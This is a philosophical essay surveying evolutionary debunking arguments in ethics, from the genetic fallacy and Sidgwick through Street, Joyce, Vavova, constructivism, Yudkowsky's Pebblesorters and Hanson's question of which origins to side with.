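Boudry thinks the whole idea of a genetic fallacy is confused, and his best example is the Ouija board. People at a séance rest their hands on a cup, and it spells out messages by moving from letter to letter. They are pushing it themselves, with muscle movements too small to notice. Boudry says that learning this surely makes it less likely that they are talking to ghosts. It does, and the calculation for the bus explains why. If the cup would spell out messages whether or not there were ghosts, the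 messages are no evidence of ghosts, and we are left with the probability we gave ghosts before the séance, which for most of us was very low. Boudry is right that origins are often informative, but we can still call it a fallacy to treat the origin as the only thing that counts.

A belief can be good even if the fact it describes did not help to cause it. Sinclair gives the example of our belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. Tomorrow's sunrise can't have caused a belief we hold today, but the belief is still good, because people would be much less likely to hold it if the sun rose only now and then.

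With moral beliefs, it is also unclear what probability we should go back to. We had some idea how often the last bus fails to run, but nobody has a good answer to what probability someone should give the claim that cruelty is wrong before taking account of anyone's moral convictions, including her own. So it is hard to say how much confidence she should lose if those convictions turn out to be no evidence.

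### Sidgwick's argument

Evolutionary debunking arguments claim that selection shaped our moral beliefs without regard to whether they were true. Such an argument needs more than the fact that these beliefs evolved, because every moral principle has an origin, as Sidgwick pointed out in *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice* (1876). Anyone who rejects a duty to avenge insults merely because it developed would also have to reject a duty to look after our children.

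Sidgwick claimed only that derivation can't separate true principles from false ones "apart from any particular theory" about how they were derived. If we learned that a king had invented the duty of revenge to keep his rivals busy killing one another, we could use that fact against revenge without casting doubt on the duty to care for children, because the fact concerns only revenge.

He also considered the broader conclusion that we should distrust all moral beliefs because the capacity for them developed slowly. He replied that every other human capacity developed too, including the ones we use to reason about evolution, so the argument would undermine itself. Higher mathematics developed long after the moral sense, and nobody trusts mathematics less because it came later.

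A critic could still object to the particular way in which morality developed. In a later paper, which Lillehammer quotes, Sidgwick said that to discredit a seemingly self-evident principle by its origin, such a critic would have to show that origins of that kind are more likely to produce false beliefs than true ones. He couldn't recall anyone attempting this systematically. His test is the right one for showing that a principle is probably false, but it is too strict for showing that we have lost our reason to believe it. For that, one only needs to show that we would have believed the principle just as readily if it had been false. The eight-ball is no more likely to produce a false belief than a true one, yet its answer gives us no reason to believe anything about the bus.

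### Beliefs and desires

All of these examples concern beliefs, which are true or false, but many of the things we call values look more like desires. Suppose somebody slips a man a pill that makes him want to collect stamps. When he finds out, he may be furious and try to get rid of the desire, or he may not mind and keep collecting. But he has no reason to think he has been mistaken, because wanting stamps isn't an opinion, and there was no fact for the desire to track.

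Sidgwick used a similar distinction to explain why the Victorians cared so much about the origin of conscience. While philosophers thought of conscience as a way of perceiving right and wrong, its history mattered no more to them than the history of our perception of space matters to a geometer. Under the influence of Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, they came to see it more as an impulse with special authority over our other impulses. That authority seemed to depend on conscience being part of the original constitution of human nature, so proof that it had developed from other impulses seemed to show that its authority was illegitimate. Sidgwick expected the theory of evolution to eliminate the idea of an original human nature. If he was right, this worry should disappear too, because no impulse would be original and conscience could not lose its authority over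 the others merely for having developed from them.

Still, valuing something often seems to involve more than wanting it. The father who gets up at three in the morning wants his daughter to be fed, but he also thinks that her hunger is a good reason to get up, and he would think less of a father who stayed in bed. If valuing includes a belief of this kind about what is good, its origin could undercut it just as the pill undercut the belief about Napoleon. This may be true even if the judgement isn't strictly a belief. Some philosophers hold that moral judgements are attitudes rather than descriptions, but that they can still be justified or unjustified. Sinclair argues that this is enough to make them open to debunking.

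What a critic of our values must show depends on what values are. If values involve beliefs about what is good, the critic must show that we would have come to hold those beliefs even if they had been false, and that nothing else supports them now. Anyone who accuses the critic of the genetic fallacy needs to say what else supports the beliefs.

If values are only desires, a critic must object to something other than their origin. A desire may depend on a false belief. A man who wants revenge because he thinks his neighbour poisoned his dog will probably stop wanting it when he learns that the dog had eaten chocolate. A desire may also conflict with something the person wants more, as a craving for cake can conflict with wanting to keep one's teeth. Evolutionary history can help us notice such conflicts, because a craving that evolved when sugar was scarce is likely to make us eat too much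 now that sugar is plentiful.

Treating values as mere desires protects them from the belief pill objection, but it also limits how we can criticize those who don't share them. If our concern for the weak is only something we want, then clever animals without it aren't mistaken. We could try to stop them, but we couldn't say they had failed to see something that we see.

### Praising a value for its origin

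People also commit the fallacy when they approve of something because of where it came from. Chae gives the example of people who defend strict gender roles by saying that men did the hunting in prehistoric times. Chae replies that the story isn't true. Chae also replies that even if it were true, we aren't cavepeople, and this second reply would be enough on its own.

Klement notes that some logic textbooks limit the genetic fallacy to condemning an idea because of its origin, although their reason, that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its merits, applies just as well to praise. For example, if a politician supports gun control even though it costs her campaign donations, we may admire her courage, but that doesn't make her right about guns.

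A value's history can sometimes count in its favour, for instance if the value came from a process that is good at finding out what helps people. But it isn't enough that the value helped our ancestors survive. Sidgwick complained that writers on evolution treated it as a kind of progress, when no biological evidence could show that its later products were better than its earlier ones. He agreed that a society has to survive before it can live well. But if being good simply meant being good at surviving, he argued, having many children would matter more than any moral or intellectual quality, and the oldest species would have the best claim to be called good because they have lasted longest. By this standard, horseshoe crabs, which were around before the dinosaurs, would be better than humans.

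## Does evolution undermine the claim to moral knowledge?

In 2006 Sharon Street and Richard Joyce each argued that evolution would have given people their moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true. They rely on much the same biology, but Joyce concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified, while Street thinks many of them are true and concludes that moral realism is false.

### Street's dilemma

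Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against anyone who holds that some truths about value are independent of everything people care about, or would care about after reflection. She means value of every kind, so the claim that you have a reason to see a doctor counts as much as the claim that stealing is wrong. Her argument goes like this:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
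2. Realists must say either that this influence had no relation to the independent truths about value or that it had one.
3. If it had none, most of our judgements about value are probably mistaken.
4. If it had one, selection must have favoured ancestors who could detect these truths, and that is a poor scientific explanation.

Since she finds both answers unacceptable, she rejects realism.

Her evidence for the influence of selection is the pattern in what people believe. Almost everywhere, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that being helped is a reason to help in return. Someone could believe instead that being helped is a reason to hurt the helper, but an ancestor who believed this would soon have run out of friends. As in her lion example, the influence she has in mind is mostly on simple feelings, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks or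 a chimpanzee's sense that one favour calls for another. She doubts that genes explain much of why some people accept a given moral judgement and others don't. (The twin studies that Miller cites suggest that genes matter more than she supposes, which would only help her.)

A realist may say that selection had nothing to do with moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. Arriving at the right values would take extraordinary luck, because people could have valued countless other things. They could have thought, for instance, that an object's being purple was a reason to scream at it. Without such luck, most of our beliefs about value would be wrong, a conclusion Street expects few realists to want to accept.

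The other answer is more attractive. The British philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that selection may have given humans the ability to respond to reasons, much as it gave cheetahs their speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one. An ancestor who felt that a baby's crying called for food fed the baby and left more descendants. That explains why the feeling spread, and adding that a baby's hunger really is a reason to feed it explains nothing more. By contrast, we can't explain why good eyesight helped our ancestors without mentioning lions and other things they needed to see, because a lion could kill them, while an independent moral truth could not affect their survival in that way.

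The simpler hypothesis also explains values that many of us would rather not have. People tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Selection could easily have favoured this, since insiders were more likely to be relatives or to return a favour. A realist can hardly say that our ancestors had discovered that outsiders matter less. He could say that the moral sense, like eyesight, is generally accurate but sometimes produces illusions. But he would then explain the illusions by their usefulness to our ancestors, and Street can explain our other moral judgments in the same way.

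The ability to discover moral truths may have been a by-product of more general abilities, like the ability to do astrophysics, which our ancestors had no use for either. Street replies that the abilities behind astrophysics dealt with physical facts from the beginning. If the ability behind moral knowledge dealt with moral truths from the beginning, the realist still has to explain why that was useful. If it didn't, she thinks it would be a fluke for something so specialised to appear, like getting an eye by accident. A realist could answer that ethics needs only the reasoning we use everywhere else. That answer depends on how far reasoning can get without moral premises.

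Pain is the realist's best example, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street points out that after certain drugs or operations, some patients report feeling the same sensation as before but no longer minding it. If this sensation is still pain, it is hard to see why it is bad for them. If it no longer counts as pain because they don't mind it, then pain is bad partly because people mind it, and minding is an attitude. This may be less of a problem for the realist than Street thinks. She accepts elsewhere that a realist can say Hitler's depravity depended on Hitler's own attitudes, as long as it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of those attitudes. A realist could similarly say that it is bad for any creature to be in a state it can't stand, even if nobody believes it is.

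### Joyce's argument

Joyce thinks that selection gave humans an innate tendency to think in moral terms because doing so helped them cooperate. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, quotes Joyce's claim that this history "nowhere…presupposes that these beliefs are true". If we can explain why people believe stealing is wrong without supposing that it is wrong, their belief is no evidence that it is. Joyce concludes that the belief has lost whatever benefit of the doubt it had, as with the Napoleon pill, not that it is false.

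Clarke-Doane thinks that if the evolutionary argument works at all, it undermines our moral beliefs and not, as Street concludes, moral realism. Suppose a man tells you about a new species of bird, and you then learn that he is a pathological liar. You stop believing in the bird, but you don't decide that facts about birds depend on what people think. Street could reply that we were never very sure about the bird, whereas we are much surer that cruelty is wrong than that moral realism is true, so if we can't keep both, we should give up realism.

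Joyce says that if his argument also discredited arithmetic, something would be wrong with it. He thinks it doesn't, because we can't explain how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors without assuming that it is true. For example, a woman hiding from one lion on her left and another on her right needs to expect two lions. Clarke-Doane replies that her survival depends on a fact about lions: if there is exactly one on the left and exactly one on the right, and no lion is in both places, there are exactly two. We can state this fact in pure logic, without mentioning numbers. The equation is about the numbers themselves, which pose no danger to her. So if Joyce's argument undermines moral beliefs, it undermines arithmetic too.

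This argument will convince people who think numbers are objects that exist independently of lions. Others may feel that the fact about lions was all they ever meant by 1 + 1 = 2, so they will see no threat to arithmetic.

One could defend moral knowledge in a similar way, by identifying moral facts with something that did matter to our ancestors. Sterelny and Fraser propose that moral facts are facts about cooperation and what supports or undermines it. Someone who knows that cheating drives partners away will do better than someone who doesn't, because the belief is true. They call this only a partial vindication, since selection for true beliefs was just one of several influences on moral thinking. Street replies to views of this kind that even if our ancestors could detect what undermined cooperation, we need some reason to think that this is what wrongness is. A gang of robbers may cooperate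 well, for example, and we still judge the robbery wrong. But in doing so we are testing the theory against our moral judgements, whose reliability was in question.

Joyce also relies on a particular history that may not be correct. Isserow notes in *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism* that such arguments traditionally start from a story about how our moral faculties could have arisen. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises doubts about the hypotheses Joyce and Street use. These doubts affect Street's argument less. She admits her evolutionary claims are speculative, but says any good causal explanation of our values that left out moral truth, Darwinian or not, would raise her dilemma. If most of our values came from our grandparents rather than our genes, a realist would still have to explain why our grandparents were likely to be right.

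Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, stresses that an evolutionary explanation is also never the whole explanation. Black-headed gulls remove empty eggshells from their nests because the white lining attracts predators. This explains why the habit evolved, but to explain why a gull removed a shell this morning, we also have to mention what it saw. Similarly, moral truth might play no part in the history of our species even if some people have reasoned their way to it. Joyce therefore needs to show that moral truth plays no part in the rest of the explanation of our moral beliefs either.

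In *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals* (2013), Joyce describes the most promising version of the argument as a modest one that tries to shift the burden of proof. Those who trust their moral beliefs would have to explain how moral facts could have influenced those beliefs. Sinclair replies that whether such an explanation exists depends on what we may assume about moral truth, and that some assumptions that would help provide one are reasonable. In his later book *Morality: From Error to Fiction*, Joyce makes the unreliability of moral intuitions part of a larger case against moral facts. In *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, Jaquet (2025) argues that Joyce's reasons for distrusting these intuitions fail under scrutiny.

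### Starting from the assumption that survival is good

A barometer can predict a storm without causing it or being caused by it, because a fall in air pressure affects both. Several realists have proposed third-factor accounts, in which something similar connects our moral beliefs with moral truth.

In David Enoch's version, the third factor is survival. Selection favoured creatures that survived long enough to reproduce, and so it led our ancestors to believe that whatever helped them survive was good. Enoch holds that survival is in fact good, so their beliefs were often true even though they never detected a moral truth. Erik Wielenberg argues that any creature able to wonder whether it has rights has the kind of mind that gives it rights, so a creature that believes it has them will be correct. Neither philosopher relies on the tracking hypothesis that Street attacks.

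The obvious objection is that they assume the values in question. Vavova's *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* compares this to a man whose optometrist warns him he may be colour-blind. He points to a chair and says it is blue and looks blue to him, so his eyes must be fine.

Darwin's bee-people could use Enoch's method too. They would say that the good of the hive is what matters, that selection led them to believe this, and that they are therefore reliable judges of when to kill a brother. Since humans and bee-people would both get a favourable result, neither can learn much from it.

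A defender of Enoch can reply that the bee-people start from a false premise and we start from a true one. This is a good answer if we are entitled to assume that our premise is true. We also use our eyes to check our eyes, and nobody thinks this makes sight unreliable. But someone who doubts his colour vision can ask a friend what colour a chair is, while someone who doubts the whole of morality can only ask people whose moral sense has the same origin.

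### Is there any neutral way to test moral beliefs?

Vavova turns this disagreement over assumptions into a dilemma for the critics. Either we may use some moral beliefs when we answer them, or we may use none.

If we may rely on some of our moral beliefs, we can say that pain is bad and survival is good, and observe that natural selection led us to believe both. We can then use these beliefs to check our other moral beliefs for mistakes. We might find many, but we would have a way to correct them.

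Vavova argues that if we may not rely on any moral beliefs, we can't have evidence that our moral beliefs are mistaken. It isn't enough to show that selection favoured useful beliefs, because it also favoured useful beliefs about cliffs and tigers, and those are mostly true, since a false belief about a cliff is likely to be fatal. The critic has to add that useful moral beliefs are often false. Most of us agree, because we think, for example, that nobody has a duty to have as many babies as possible. But that is a moral belief. Without any moral beliefs, we couldn't rule out that morality consists entirely of maximising one's descendants, in which case selection would have been a very reliable guide to it.

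Street's sailor has the same problem, because he can't know that the current is carrying him away from Bermuda unless he has some idea where Bermuda is.

A critic might reply that a sailor who has no idea where Bermuda is can't know that he is going the wrong way, but shouldn't expect to arrive either. And Joyce claimed only that we have no good reason to hold our moral beliefs, not that they are probably false. Vavova accepts that she hasn't shown these beliefs to be reliable, but argues that evolution gives us no new reason to doubt them. A demand that we justify our moral beliefs without relying on any of them would be just as hard to meet if we hadn't evolved, and sceptics have long made the same demand about perception.

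I think that's right about the attempt to discredit every moral belief at once.

 Vavova's argument is less of an obstacle to someone who doubts only some moral beliefs, because that person can rely on the rest.

Koon (2021) tries to rebuild the general argument on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one's own thinking is working, and returns to the project in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (2024). On this view, people should be only as confident as they can expect to be reliable. If a doctor at the end of a double shift learns that doctors as tired as she is get half their doses wrong, she should be less sure of the dose she has just worked out, even if she can find no error in it. But that error rate comes from checking doses against the correct ones. We have no list of correct answers against which to check our moral instincts, so anyone who applies this idea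 to morality has to find another way to say how reliable we should expect to be.

### Could we easily have believed something else?

Street says that without a link between selection and moral truth, it would be a coincidence if our moral beliefs were true. Clarke-Doane asks what kind of coincidence would give us a reason to stop believing them. He considers two kinds, which correspond to the stuck thermometer and thermometers from different factories.

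One objection to moral knowledge is that we might have held the same moral beliefs even if they had been false. But basic moral truths, such as that it is wrong to hurt people for fun, are usually thought to be necessary, so if they are true at all, they couldn't have been false. Even if we can imagine that they were, it seems too strict to require that we would then not have believed them. If atoms arranged in the shape of a chair somehow failed to make up a chair, we would still believe we were sitting on one, and nobody gives up believing in chairs for that reason.

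The other possibility is that we could easily have ended up with false moral beliefs. Since the basic moral truths couldn't have been different, this could happen only if our beliefs could easily have been different. An evolutionary explanation doesn't show that they could. Suppose selection made the probability 0.99 that parents would believe they should feed their children. If that belief is true, it is a necessary truth, so its probability is 1. The probability that we would hold the belief and that it would be true is therefore also 0.99, which leaves only one chance in a hundred that we would miss this truth.

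On this view, the more contingent a value is, the more reason evolution gives us to doubt it. If keeping promises was likely to evolve and concern for those who can never repay us was less likely to, evolution gives us more reason to doubt that concern, although many people are at least as sure of it as they are of the value of keeping promises.

Clarke-Doane's conclusion depends on the principle that information can undermine all our beliefs about a subject only by giving us reason to think that we would have held them even if they had been false, or that we could easily have held false ones. He says it is uncertain whether this principle is true. A case that counts against it is an imaginary world where everyone is born believing that the trillionth digit of pi is 7, because of some feature of the brain that evolution was bound to produce. If the digit is 7, nobody there could easily have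 got it wrong. But anyone who learned where the belief came from should surely stop relying on it until a computer had checked the digit.

Mogensen agrees that contingency is what matters, but he uses it to argue against our moral beliefs. He thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to the fact that selection didn't favour true moral beliefs as such, and he argues that this fact doesn't discredit them. In his view, evidence that our moral outlook depends on arbitrary details of our ancestry can discredit them. He compares this kind of dependence to the whale's tail, which is horizontal, while a fish's tail fin is vertical. A horizontal tail has no special advantage where whales live, but whales have one because they descend from land mammals that ran by bending their spines up and down. If some of our moral beliefs are like this, another species could have solved the same social problems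 with different beliefs and had just as much reason to trust them.

Mogensen connects this with how we should respond to disagreement. If you met a bee-person who was as clever and well informed as you are, and she defended killing brothers, you might reasonably become less sure of your own view. You would at least want to know what made you the better judge. It is less clear why her view should worry you if she doesn't exist. For almost any belief, we can imagine an intelligent creature that rejects it, and we can't let all of them change our minds. Presumably the ones that matter are those that evolution could quite easily have produced, but nobody yet knows which those are.

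### Keeping some values and rejecting others

Most people don't simply accept the feelings they inherited. Many have come to believe that outsiders matter as much as members of their own group, even when they strongly feel otherwise. A moral realist can cite this as evidence that reasoning corrects the feelings that natural selection produced.

Street argues that we can't rely on reflection to correct selection's influence on our values. When we reflect on one value, we judge it by others, and selection influenced those too. If most of them are wrong, we are using mistaken values to correct mistaken values. Her argument is strong against anyone who already accepts that selection had no relation to moral truth. If a ship's five clocks were all set at random, the crew could compare them and discover that at least four are wrong, but they couldn't learn the time. If most of the clocks are roughly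 right, however, comparing them is a good way to find the bad one. Whether reflection helps therefore depends on how accurate our values were to begin with, and Street and the realist disagree about that.

Some philosophers avoid this problem by using evolution only against particular values. Dale and Saad think arguments against all our values at once are arguably the least plausible kind, because it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so much of what we believe. In one of the narrower arguments they summarise, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undercuts egoism, the view that each person should pursue only their own good, but not universal benevolence, which gives everyone's good equal weight. Selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their families, but it much less easily explains why anyone would believe that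 a stranger's good matters just as much. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore think reason better explains that belief.

Joshua Greene, an American psychologist and philosopher, argues similarly against deontological judgements, which forbid certain acts even when those acts would have the best results. In one example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would pull a switch to send it towards one person instead, but would refuse to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene thinks the refusal comes from an automatic emotional reaction to personal violence, which made sense among our ancestors. He puts more trust in the consequentialist judgement that it is better for one person to die than five.

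Guy Kahane worries that such arguments would also discredit the values their proponents want to keep. Someone who gives everyone's good equal weight needs to know what is good for people, and the usual answer includes pleasure and freedom from pain. But few beliefs are easier to explain by selection than the belief that pain is bad. If a simple evolutionary explanation discredits our preference for our own children, it should discredit this belief as well. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would then have a duty to promote everyone's good equally without knowing what that good is. Greene has the same problem, because it is better for five people to live only if their lives are worth something.

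To keep the argument from extending to other beliefs, its defenders need to object to something more specific than an evolutionary origin. Greene might say that our reaction to the footbridge case depends on whether we would have to use our hands, and that this can't matter morally. This is reasonable, but it is a moral judgement, and the objection to our reaction depends mostly on it. The evolutionary history mainly explains why the reaction stays so strong when we can't find a good reason for it.

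The same is true of the two preferences that Street traces to selection, for our own children and for our own group. Both probably evolved because they helped our ancestors' relatives and allies. Many parents who think carefully about their love for their children still believe they should put their children first, on the grounds that a child needs somebody in particular to look after her. But people who examine their dislike of foreigners often find much less justification for it.

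## Are values arbitrary if they could have been different?

A mother may examine her love for her children, decide that she is right to put them first, and still feel uneasy because she might have been just as sure of something else if her ancestors had lived differently. People who feel this way often call human values arbitrary, a word that can mean at least four things.

### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

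Sometimes "arbitrary" means chosen for no reason, as when a shopper picks one of two identical tins of soup. Parental love isn't arbitrary in this sense, because nobody chose it and it didn't spread by accident. Mutations arose by chance, so some details of our values may resemble coin tosses. But having a history doesn't make a value random, since, as Yudkowsky points out on Read the Sequences, random noise is what lacks a history.

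"Arbitrary" can also mean that something might have been otherwise. Contingent values are arbitrary in this sense by definition, but so are most of the things people care about. A man may have met his wife because he missed a train. If he had caught it, he would probably have married somebody else, but that gives him no reason to be less loyal to his wife.

Other people call a value arbitrary if it doesn't bind every mind. The duty to spare one's brother, for example, perhaps doesn't bind people who evolved to live like bees. Contingency alone can't settle this, because a moral realist will say that such people have the duty whether or not they evolved to recognise it. To show that they don't, one needs a theory of what makes a value binding. Universal agreement wouldn't settle it either, since strangers wouldn't deserve contempt just because every intelligent species had evolved to despise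 them.

Finally, people call a value arbitrary when no further reason supports it. A mother can say that she buys medicine because she wants her son to get well, but if someone asks why she wants that, she may have nothing to add. All terminal values are like this, whatever their history. Even if evolution could only have produced loving parents, she would be no better able to answer.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, one speaker tries to justify our values by arguing that altruism takes us outside ourselves and gives life a higher meaning. The other replies that this only appeals to slightly different values, and asks why anyone should give more attention to a standard beyond humanity, if there were one, than to human life itself. The question is fair, because such a standard could guide only someone who already cared about it. Still, our values may have more support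 than this suggests. A mother's love for her son fits with her belief that suffering is bad, and each can make the other more credible even if neither is more basic.

### Reasons that depend on the valuer

Contingency matters a great deal in Street's theory of what makes values binding. She is a constructivist, who thinks that truths about value are whatever follows from the standpoint of beings who already value things. She illustrates the idea with a view on which a person has a reason to do something if they would judge that they had one in reflective equilibrium, once their judgements fit together.

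On this view, people can be wrong about their reasons. Suppose a man finds a lump on his neck and insists that he has no reason to see a doctor. If he wants to watch his daughter grow up, and would admit on reflection that this matters more to him than his fear of hospitals, he has a reason to go even though he denies it.

Constructivism also lets Street avoid the dilemma she poses for realists. If truths about value depend on what people value, and selection shaped what people value, it is no coincidence that selection led people towards those truths.

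Constructivists disagree about how much follows from valuing things at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Kantian constructivists think that moral obligations come from our nature as rational agents and therefore bind every rational being. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard is the best-known defender of this view. Roughly, she argues that anyone who thinks her choosing something makes it worth doing must value the capacity to choose, and so must value it in other people too. If she is right, even rational beings who had evolved to live like bees would have moral obligations to their brothers.

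Laurence (2013), in *Constructivism in Practical Philosophy*, describes Street's reply. Korsgaard presents the value of humanity as the answer to why we have reason to take anything to be a reason. Street thinks this question makes no sense. A person can doubt one of her reasons by comparing it with others, but if she sets aside everything she values, she has nothing left to judge by. The question is a little like asking whether Paris is further away without saying from where or than what.

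Street calls her position Humean, after the philosopher David Hume, who denied that reason alone could give anyone a goal. On her view, whether people have moral reasons depends on what they happen to value. She accepts that a Caligula whose values were perfectly coherent, and who wanted above all to torture people however much he reflected, could have conclusive reasons to do it.

Street imagines a species of rational social insects to show what living with this contingency might be like. Some are philosophers who accept constructivism, so they know that their values don't follow from reason as such. They still affirm, consistently and joyfully, that only their queen has value. Laurence describes the resulting picture of morality as "contingent but no less dear for that".

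Humans can take the same attitude. A mother who learns that pure reason doesn't require her to love her son has learned something about reason, but this gives her grounds for loving him less only if she thinks people should care solely about what reason requires of everyone, and hardly anyone thinks that. Some readers will find this answer too easy because they think morality, unlike love, makes demands on everyone. A mother doesn't expect strangers to love her son as she does, but she expects them not to hurt him, whatever they value.

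Carla Bagnoli, a Kantian constructivist, makes this objection. She argues that some ethical judgements are supposed to have authority over everyone, and that Humean constructivists either can't make sense of this authority or can't fully justify it. Street can say that we have excellent reasons to stop Caligula and to lock him up afterwards, but not that his victims' screams give him a reason to stop. Most people believe that the screams do give him a reason, so this is a real weakness in her view. But it supports the Kantians only if they can show where such a reason comes from, which depends on arguments like Korsgaard's.

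One compromise is that some reasons apply to all social beings, though not to every possible mind. Bagnoli quotes the philosopher Julia Driver, who thinks such reasons follow from how social beings evaluate things, and suggests that these beings treat another's well-being as at least some reason to act. Street's insects look like a counterexample. An insect might feed her sister every day, but only because the sister feeds the queen, and she would stop as soon as the sister was too old to work. A defender of Driver could say that these insects cooperate efficiently but have no morality. Even if that is true, it wouldn't give them a reason to feed a sister who can no longer work.

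Constructivists also have to explain how reflection decides between values without relying on truths about value. The man with the lump could make his judgements consistent by overcoming his fear of hospitals or by caring less about his daughter. We think he should overcome his fear because his daughter matters more. In Laurence's summary, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that reflective equilibrium often has to use sound judgements of this kind. If so, those judgements can't be true merely because reflection produces them.

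Street could answer that the value the man is more committed to should win. But people are committed to their values in different ways. An alcoholic may want a drink more than anything else and still want to be rid of the craving. Michael Bratman, another philosopher in the volume Laurence reviews, argues that such differences in commitment and identification are a problem for Street's account. To work out what follows from a person's values, we have to know which of her motives count as her values and how those values rank.

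### Prime-numbered heaps

Yudkowsky agrees with Street that no argument can move a mind that values nothing. But he doesn't conclude that what is right depends on the creature. In 2008 he invented the Pebblesorters, a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps whose size is a prime number. They are pleased by a heap of 7 or 13 but upset by a heap of 8. They can make mistakes, as people do in ethics. For example, a Pebblesorter might be proud of a heap of 91 until a neighbour showed that 91 is 7 times 13.

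In Yudkowsky's view, "right" names a fixed standard, much as "prime" does, and actual human values determine which standard it names. That standard is something like what people would approve of if they knew more and thought better, because what they approve of today may reflect ignorance or bad reasoning. Once the word has its meaning, the standard doesn't change with the values of whoever is using it. Similarly, if English speakers had always used "seven" for the number eight, they would say that spiders have seven legs, but spiders would have as many legs as they do now.

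A different history would therefore have changed what creatures pursue but not what is right. If our ancestors had evolved into Pebblesorters, they would have sorted pebbles while a baby starved beside them, and that would have been wrong even though they wouldn't have cared. Street would say that such creatures had no reason to feed the baby unless one followed from something they valued.

An obvious objection is that the Pebblesorters can say the same about "prime". A Pebblesorter philosopher could say that the correct size for a heap is fixed, and that humans who leave eight pebbles together are acting incorrectly, however they evolved. Each species would then pass its own test and fail the other's, and we seem to use the human test only because we were born human.

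Yudkowsky would agree with nearly everything this philosopher says. Eight isn't prime, and nothing about human evolution could make it so. But he denies that humans and Pebblesorters disagree. Humans can accept every true statement about which heaps are prime. The Pebblesorters could learn what "right" means, accept that it is right to feed babies, and still go back to sorting pebbles. If someone asks whether one should do what is right or what is prime, Yudkowsky answers that one should do what is right, because that is what "should" means.

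This follows from his view that there is no neutral standpoint from which to choose values, though it sounds like a trick. In the dialogue on Read the Sequences, one speaker is amazed that evolution led us to praise love and not hate. The other replies that the first must be imagining "a ghost of perfect emptiness", with no values at all, that would admire love too. Without such a ghost, the first speaker is amazed only that people's values "coincide with themselves".

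Yudkowsky's reply works well against the charge that a different history would have made cruelty right. It offers little to anyone who hoped that morality had authority over the Pebblesorters. We can tell them that ignoring the baby isn't right, but this gives them no more reason to stop than we would have if we learned that the number of coins in our pockets isn't prime. Yudkowsky is close to Street on whom morality can motivate. He could say "right by human standards" wherever he says "right" and keep most of his position.

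Yudkowsky has a reason not to talk that way, however. A father who gets up to feed his daughter is trying to feed her, not to meet a human standard. It would be a strange mistake for him to think her hunger mattered because humans happen to mind it. Yudkowsky's way of speaking is a better fit for what people care about, even if the underlying facts are the same.

Pebblesorters are also unusually harmless. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans meet insect-like crystalline aliens who eat their own children, although the children are conscious and suffer. The aliens' word for "good" translates as "to eat children". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recounts that they endorse the practice on reflection and kept it even when they could have changed.

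That translation suits the fixed-standard view, because it means that humans and aliens are talking about different things. But a translator might object that if the aliens use the word to praise each other and to decide what to do, "good" seems the natural translation, and then they do disagree with us about what is good. We would expect the same war under either translation, but Yudkowsky's claim that there is no disagreement depends on translating the word by what it applies to rather than by how speakers use it.

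The view also assumes that human values define a single standard. If Wei Dai is right that careful reflection could lead some people to simple values and others to complicated ones, the two groups may use "right" to refer to different standards. Two people arguing about whether a painless life of endless repetition would be good might then disagree no more than a human and a Pebblesorter do, even though both would feel that they disagree.

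### Values that nobody could derive again

We can also understand the contingency of our values without calling them arbitrary. Suppose that every speaker and every record of Basque disappeared. Basque has no known living relatives, so nobody could recover its vocabulary by comparing other languages. Linguists could work out that the language must have had some way to ask questions and say no, but not that its word for a mountain was *mendi*.

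If people forgot about prime numbers, they could find them again. Anyone who tried to arrange pebbles in equal rows would notice that some numbers of pebbles only fit in a single line. A principle generates the primes, but none generates *mendi*, the Basque word for mountain. Yet a Basque speaker who wants to be understood can't call a mountain anything she likes, and her language isn't worthless just because it could have been different.

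If human values were lost, some might be rediscovered and others might not. Creatures that meet repeatedly have good reason to keep their promises, so a society that lost the habit might well discover it again. Concern for those who can never repay us seems less certain to return. Yudkowsky believes that human values have no short description. He writes on Read the Sequences that evolution's single criterion of fitness "shattered into a thousand values". Knowing the criterion wouldn't be enough to recover those values, because one would also need to know in detail how our ancestors lived and what their brains were like.

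The comparison with Basque is incomplete because a person who has forgotten her first language may badly want to learn it again, while a person who has stopped caring about strangers doesn't miss caring about them. Missing it would be a way of still caring. People who lost such a value could not derive it again and would not want to.

A value can be hard to reconstruct once it is lost, which is a reason to be careful before giving one up. People can usually drop a pointless value later, but someone who drops a good one may never find out that she made a mistake. This doesn't justify keeping every value, though. A family feud, or the exact contempt that one village feels for the next, is as hard to reconstruct as a friendship. Nobody needs to keep these going in case they turn out to be important, because a competent historian can record them.

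### Which origin should a person side with?

People who keep some of the values that history gave them and reject others need a way to decide which to keep. The economist Robin Hanson raises this problem in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*. He notes that our values work tolerably well in the situations we usually meet, but that most of us would hardly know what to do in a situation picked at random from all possible ones. For example, few people have a settled opinion on whether a person should be free to make a million copies of her mind.

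Hanson compares extending our values to such cases with fitting a curve to scattered points. The points are our past choices and our intuitions about imagined ones. A simple curve will miss some of them, and we treat those as errors. Knowing what caused our choices may suggest a deeper and simpler curve, but we have to decide which causes belong to us and which merely interfered.

At one extreme, a person could embrace every influence. If she bought a red car because the salesman happened to show it to her first, she would now consider herself someone who values red cars. At the other extreme, she could see herself as a product of natural selection, acting on ideas as well as genes, whose real aim is continued evolutionary success. She would treat everything else about herself as a trait that may or may not serve that aim, and reject any trait that turned out not to help her descendants in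 the long run.

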